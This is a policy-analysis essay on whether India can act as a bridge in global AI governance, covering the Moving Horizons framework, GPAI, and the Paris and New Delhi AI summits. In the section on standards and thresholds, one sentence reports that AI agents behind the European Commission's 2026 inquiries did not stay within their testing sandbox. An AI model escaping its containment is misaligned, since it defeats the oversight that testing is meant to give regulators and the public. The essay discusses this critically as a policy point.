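India had plenty of data, but government bodies kept it in different formats and little of it had the labels that developers need. These problems affected testing as well as development, since testers need reliable local answers to compare with a model's output. AI4Bharat, a group at the Indian Institute of Technology Madras, provided some good material to start from. It was developing open resources in 22 languages, including 74.8 million pairs of instructions and responses.

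Nandi and Yadav call their mix of partnerships and home-built capabilities "collaborative self-reliance", and they want a timetable for moving from the first to the second. They also recommend common standards for government data, support for open-source developers, and training for regulators, patent officers and lawyers. But nearly all their figures measure India's ability to build AI. Nandi and Yadav do not estimate how many regulators or auditors India has or needs, although the *Moving Horizons* framework depends most on those people.

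### Standard-setters, thresholds and costs

The most obvious omission from *Moving Horizons* is an international body to set standards. Saran and colleagues ask only for "multilateral cooperation". If that means existing bodies, the countries with the most experts will probably dominate the drafting. Nandi's later reference to ISO 42001 partly fills the gap, since ISO's members are national standards organisations, including India's. According to Kubernein Initiative (2025), the UN advisory body proposed an AI Standards Exchange in September 2024, but getting governments to adopt the same standards is harder than comparing them.

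The framework also has no risk thresholds. Two countries could follow it faithfully and reach opposite conclusions about the cotton app, one leaving it to self-regulation and the other sending it straight to a regulator. Saran and colleagues could reply that countries tolerate different levels of risk and that fixed thresholds would soon go out of date. Those are fair reasons to let governments set their own thresholds, but companies still need to know in advance what will trigger a penalty. The omission is also awkward because Saran and colleagues criticise the treaty for vague obligations.

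The vaccine comparison is limited because a vaccine has a defined use and stays the same after approval, while a general-purpose model has countless uses and its developer may update it every few months. The best reply is to test each application as well as the model, and the report partly supports this by suggesting a study of what happens when developers adapt imported models for local use. Regular audits could catch later changes, and the treaty also provides for new tests after significant modifications. Even so, a farmer can ask a cotton app about a loan or a sick child, which tests of the app's intended use may not cover. The sandbox stage also assumes that the system stays in the sandbox, but the AI agents behind the European Commission's 2026 inquiries did not. This matters far more for the most capable agents than for a farming chatbot.

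Cost is the hardest problem for poorer countries. Nandi suggests scaling duties to company size, which protects small firms but doesn't fund a regulator. Common standards would make it easier for countries to share auditors and accept each other's results for the parts of a test that don't depend on local conditions. Senegal could then rely on someone else's check of a model's security. It would still have to pay for testing in Wolof, which few other countries have a reason to do.

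## India as a bridge between camps

Common AI standards need agreement among governments that want different rules, and several commentators think India could help broker it. Rich and developing countries disagree over access to AI and who writes its rules. Governments also disagree over whether those rules should be light or voluntary, as the United States under President Trump above all prefers, or binding law, as the European Union above all prefers. Since the United States and the EU are both rich but disagree on this second question, a country could help settle one disagreement without affecting the other.

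"Bridge" can also mean three jobs. A country can host talks, which includes choosing the guests and the agenda. It can draft a text that both sides accept. Or it can win concessions from one side for the other, such as money, chips, a vote or a legal guarantee. Hosting is the easiest to see, but it is the weakest evidence that a country is acting as a bridge. Drafting is stronger evidence, although a drafter can get signatures by deleting whatever anyone objects to.

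### Nandi's middle position

In her 2025 brief, Nandi writes that India has taken "a reflective approach to innovation", without a "rush to regulate" and without ignoring "unbridled innovation". This describes Indian domestic policy. It places India somewhere between the camps, which is a weaker claim than that India can reconcile them. Nandi also begins the sentence with "Like many emerging economies", so she doesn't present the position as unique to India.

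Her work in ORF's January 2025 compendium doesn't go much further. In their editors' note in *India's AI Imperative*, Nandi, Chandola and Sarma (2025) describe a country adapting to the camps. They write that India must "navigate the currents" from the world's centres of AI innovation and regulation, which shape the conditions under which it builds its own AI. In a chapter, Nandi, Basu Chandola and Debajyoti Chakravarty argue that India, unlike China and the United States, balances state-led and market-led development, and that it needs foreign partners for things like computing power. They want Indian institutions to support the country's technology agreements with Washington and its cooperation within GPAI.

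Nandi's chapter on computing shows why partners matter to India. The country was aiming for 10,000 GPUs, the chips that train and run AI models, while Meta alone planned to have the equivalent of 600,000.

The chapter Nandi wrote with Chandola and Chakravarty also shows how unstable a middle position can be. They wrote that India, "unlike" the EU and the US, did not want to regulate AI heavily, which made India the most lenient of the three. That same month, Trump revoked his predecessor's executive order on AI. A year later, in "Brave New World", Nandi and her four co-authors described American policy as deregulatory. India had ended up in the middle partly because the United States had become more lenient than India. Nandi, Chandola and Chakravarty describe Indian policy as also having shifted, going "back and forth" between a hands-off approach and intervention.

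"Brave New World" is the most international of these pieces. It appeared in ORF Middle East's *ORF Global Quarterly* (2026), shortly before India hosted the AI Impact Summit. Nandi and her co-authors call for "a shared baseline of values" that countries could implement differently, which is close to responsive harmonisation. They expect the Global South to become more prominent in AI governance, and cite a 2025 statement by the BRICS leaders and India's own guidelines as groundwork. But they look to GPAI and the UN's new Global Dialogue on AI Governance to build consensus, and warn that most of what such forums produce will not be binding.

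### Leader, representative or bridge

Other contributors to the compendium make larger claims for India. Vivek Mishra and Pankaj Fanase call it "a leader of the Global South". Shairee Malhotra thinks an Indian approach could become a model for other developing countries if it combined innovation with the protection of rights. Neither role is quite that of a mediator, because a leader argues for one side and other countries can copy a model without any negotiation.

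*Going Big on Applied AI*, which the German Marshall Fund published during the February 2026 summit, describes India as positioning itself as an agenda setter and "a representative of the 'Global South'". This role raises the same problem. The better India represents developing countries, the less reason rich countries have to treat it as neutral. As an advocate, India can still be useful to both sides, just as a trade union negotiator is useful to an employer who wants a deal.

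Jeffrey Bean of ORF America, ORF's sister organisation, makes the most explicit claim about India as a bridge. In *Impact, Development, and Deployment*, he wrote in March 2026 that India was "attempting to serve as a bridge" between the leading technology-producing countries and the societies where AI could do most for healthcare, education and farming. The bridge he describes is mainly for products. He called its success uncertain because poor infrastructure and regulatory barriers deter private investors, and Chinese companies are already selling cheap technology across Africa, Latin America and Asia.

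The Hans India's news report *New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact adopted* is closer to the diplomatic meaning of "bridge". It presents the summit's voluntary approach as an effort to bridge the priorities of advanced AI economies and those of developing countries that want access to the technology.

### GPAI in 2024 and Paris in 2025

India was chairing GPAI in 2024 when the forum merged its work with the OECD's. Members outside the OECD, such as Brazil, Senegal and India itself, risked having a lower status than OECD members after the merger. According to the German Marshall Fund, India successfully pushed for both groups to have equal standing.

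This is the best evidence that India has won a concession. It was specific, it helped countries other than India, and India used its position as chair to get it. But the German Marshall Fund piece covers it in one sentence, without naming anyone who resisted or describing what they wanted instead. If nobody objected, India didn't win very much. Equal standing also helped only GPAI's few members from the Global South.

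In February 2025 Narendra Modi, India's prime minister, co-chaired the AI Action Summit in Paris with President Emmanuel Macron of France. India had been active in the working groups beforehand, according to Tech Policy Press' *India Will Host the Next Global AI Summit*. Modi told the summit that governance was also about "ensuring access for all", especially in the Global South, where computing power, talent, data and money were scarcest. Abhijay A (2025), in *India's role in shaping inclusive AI governance*, took the summit as a sign of India's growing role and its duty to advance the Global South's interests, but admitted that India's own place in AI was not yet firmly established.

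The Paris summit statement made reducing digital divides a priority. According to The Wire's *Paris AI Summit India Urges Global Standards*, 61 countries, including China, backed the statement, but the United States and Britain did not. The Wire cites a Financial Times report in which an unnamed official said that language about coordinating "global AI governance" had deterred the Americans.

The co-chairs did not find a text that both sides would accept, even though it was only a statement. It is hard to know how much of that was India's fault. France was the host, and the Council of the EU's *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (2025) shows that EU delegations had the text by 7 February, three days before the summit opened.

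### The New Delhi summit and its declaration

India had much more control over the AI Impact Summit of 16–20 February 2026, and hosted it mostly successfully. The newsletter article *Global AI Summit Shows Optimism* reports that representatives of more than 100 countries attended, including the leaders of Brazil, France, Bolivia, Mauritius and Sri Lanka, as well as the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google's parent company. It also quotes a participant who found Chinese participation "almost nonexistent" because the dates overlapped with Chinese New Year, which made them a strange choice for a country that hopes to bring rivals together.

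China signed anyway. Ninety countries, the EU and the International Fund for Agricultural Development, a UN agency, endorsed the final text, published by India's Ministry of External Affairs (2026). The signatories include the United States and China, Russia and Ukraine, Iran and Israel, and Britain. India therefore succeeded at the drafting, where the Paris co-chairs had failed.

India bridged the camps largely by avoiding the argument over formal governance. The Paris statement called for coordination in global AI governance, but the New Delhi declaration does not contain the words "governance", "regulation", "safety" or "risk". In the section on secure and trusted AI, the signatories recognise the importance of security, "industry-led voluntary measures", technical solutions and policy frameworks "that enable innovation". Brookings' *Takeaways from the India AI Impact Summit* (2026) suggests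 that the American signature may mean Washington will support voluntary cooperation while still opposing formal global governance. If so, the United States did not have to change its position. The governments that prefer binding rules gave up more in the wording, although this mattered less for the EU, whose AI Act applies regardless of what the declaration leaves out.

Negotiation over the declaration finished before the leaders arrived. The Council of the EU's *AI Impact Summit Declaration* (2026) contains the revised draft that EU delegations received on 10 February. That draft matches the final version except for a few small corrections and the list of endorsers. "Revised" implies that somebody had asked for changes, but the draft doesn't show who asked or who made concessions.

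On 20 February India's IT minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, delayed publication of the AI summit statement by a day. "We are just trying to maximise the number," he told reporters, according to The Daily Tribune's *AI summit statement delayed to 'maximise' signatories*. He had more than 70 signatories by then and hoped to pass 80. More countries signed during the delay, and the text did not change.

The declaration commits its signatories to very little. Mostly they "recognize" or "take note of" initiatives that others may join, and the word "voluntary" appears ten times. The initiatives are:

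- a charter on wider access to basic AI resources;
- the Global AI Impact Commons, for copying uses of AI that have worked elsewhere;
- the Trusted AI Commons, a shared collection of testing tools, benchmarks and good practice;
- a network of scientific institutions that pool their AI research capabilities;
- a platform for exchanging lessons about AI and social empowerment;
- principles and handbooks on retraining workers and on energy-efficient AI.

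The declaration has no budget or deadlines, and nobody is assigned to check what the signatories do. The Council of the EU's *Declaration to be endorsed by the Commission on behalf of the Union* (2026) classifies it as a "non-binding instrument", so a government could sign it and do nothing without violating it.

Some of the initiatives could still be useful. A free collection of tests would help regulators that can't afford to design their own, a problem that *Moving Horizons* leaves unsolved for poorer countries. The collection's usefulness depends on whether anyone maintains it and adds tests in less widely spoken languages.

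Developing countries may have gained more from announcements made alongside the declaration. Michael Kratsios, who led the American delegation, announced an AI programme within the Peace Corps (the US volunteer service) and new World Bank funding for countries to buy AI systems, according to NBC News' *India's AI summit draws global leaders, big pledges and some chaos*. This would help a health ministry with no budget for software. But Brookings describes the American message at the summit as being about exporting American chips, cloud services and models, so some of the money may well return to American companies. There is also no sign that India bargained for the programme or the funding.

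India has a better claim to the two New Delhi Frontier AI Impact Commitments, which Vaishnaw announced himself. As Bean describes them, participating organisations will publish findings from anonymised data on how people use AI, to help governments track AI's effects on jobs and skills. They will also work on how well AI performs in different languages and cultures. The language commitment addresses a long-standing complaint from developing countries. It would be more useful if it named the languages, since companies already have a commercial reason to improve performance in Hindi but hardly any reason to do so in Wolof.

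### What the critics and defenders make of it

Amba Kak, co-executive director of the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the AI industry, told the news agency AFP that the declaration was "another round of generic voluntary promises" (Free Malaysia Today, *Global summit calls for secure, trustworthy, robust AI*, 2026). She saw the long list of signatories, especially the United States, as evidence that the AI industry approved of the agenda and that the agenda would not protect the public.

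She is right about the promises, but her inference from the signatures is weaker, because governments sign harmless texts for many reasons, including politeness to the host. Still, Nandi would find it hard to disagree with the main complaint, since she had already made it with Saran and Patil in *Moving Horizons*.

In *What got lost in the global AI summit circuit?*, Alanoca and Okolo (2026) report complaints of corporate capture and the physical exclusion of civil society at the summit, despite a recorded attendance of 600,000. These complaints matter for the idea of India as a bridge because governments are not the only parties to the dispute. A summit could bring the American and Kenyan governments closer while leaving out the Kenyans who label data for American companies.

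But Alanoca and Okolo also credit the summit with a less Western-centred agenda, and India's defenders are most convincing on this point. Nidhi Singh (2026), of Carnegie India, argues that the summit made the spread of AI and its results for development "legitimate organizing principles" for international cooperation. She suggests that governments had previously treated them as secondary concerns to deal with after safety. *The Global South can shape AI in practical terms*, an essay written before the summit, makes a similar case for India as host, arguing that the next phase of AI depends on whether billions of people, especially in the Global South, can use it safely and affordably.

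India changed the agenda by hosting the summit, and to that extent the complaint that hosting is not influence goes too far. An official from a small country who wants to discuss the price of computing power has an easier time when the summit has a section on it, and can quote the declaration afterwards. But hosting only gave India influence over the subject of the conversation, and that influence is temporary, since the Swiss will have the same advantage at the next summit, in Geneva in 2027. People who worry most about dangerous AI could also fairly say that India moved the agenda from one camp's priority to another's without reconciling the two.

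### Whether India can speak for poorer countries

India also has its own interests. Nandi describes it as the world's fourth-largest economy, which must keep pace with the "breakneck speed" of AI innovation. With Chandola and Chakravarty, she writes that India "strives to lead the world in AI". Bean reports that by the time of the summit it had 38,000 subsidised GPUs and planned to add 20,000 more. The German Marshall Fund says India is positioning itself as a hub for deploying AI across the Global South. That would make India a supplier to the countries it speaks for. Malawi, for example, might want stricter rules for imported AI systems than Indian exporters would.

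The list of endorsers gives some idea of India's reach. Only twelve of the 90 countries are African, and Nigeria and South Africa are not among them. Twelve is still an improvement on the six African countries that had joined any of the seven initiatives in the UN advisory body's 2024 count. Argentina is also missing, as is Pakistan, which fought a four-day conflict with India in 2025. The list doesn't include countries' reasons for not endorsing.

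A mediator can still have interests of its own, and a country with nothing at stake would struggle to get the head of OpenAI to attend its summit. India's interests often overlap with those of poorer countries. Like them, it needs cheaper computing power and models that work in more languages, and equal standing in GPAI for India meant equal standing for Senegal. Their interests overlap least when a resource is scarce and India can get it without them.

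That happened within months of the summit. In a July 2026 article for ORF Middle East reviewing the year so far, Siddharth Yadav, one of Nandi's co-authors on "Brave New World", writes that the summit "briefly suggested" multilateral talks were opening up to the Global South, but that bilateral deals then regained ground. His main example is Claude Mythos, an Anthropic model whose hacking abilities had alarmed regulators. Anthropic gave access only to selected users, through a programme called Project Glasswing, and India became one of the few countries with access in late May. On 12 June the White House ordered Anthropic to restrict the model to Americans. India had obtained access for itself, with no apparent benefit to other developing countries, and could not keep it.

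Yadav thinks developing countries have some leverage from their huge numbers of AI users and the authority earned by hosting summits, but writes that "none of it is yet converted into outcomes." That seems fair in India's case, except possibly for GPAI.

India's position between the United States and China is even weaker. In the ORF compendium, Antara Ghosal Singh reviews Chinese-language commentary and finds that many observers in China think India is likely to benefit from American technology partnerships and want to stop it from "playing spoiler" in the AI competition. China can sign a declaration drafted in New Delhi without accepting India as a mediator.

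The UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance may reduce the need for a bridge between camps, because Nigeria, Pakistan and Argentina could speak for themselves at its July 2026 meeting. But the dialogue is a forum for discussion and cannot impose rules. If its members want a common text, someone will have to draft one that satisfies 193 governments, which will be harder than satisfying the 90 that signed in New Delhi.
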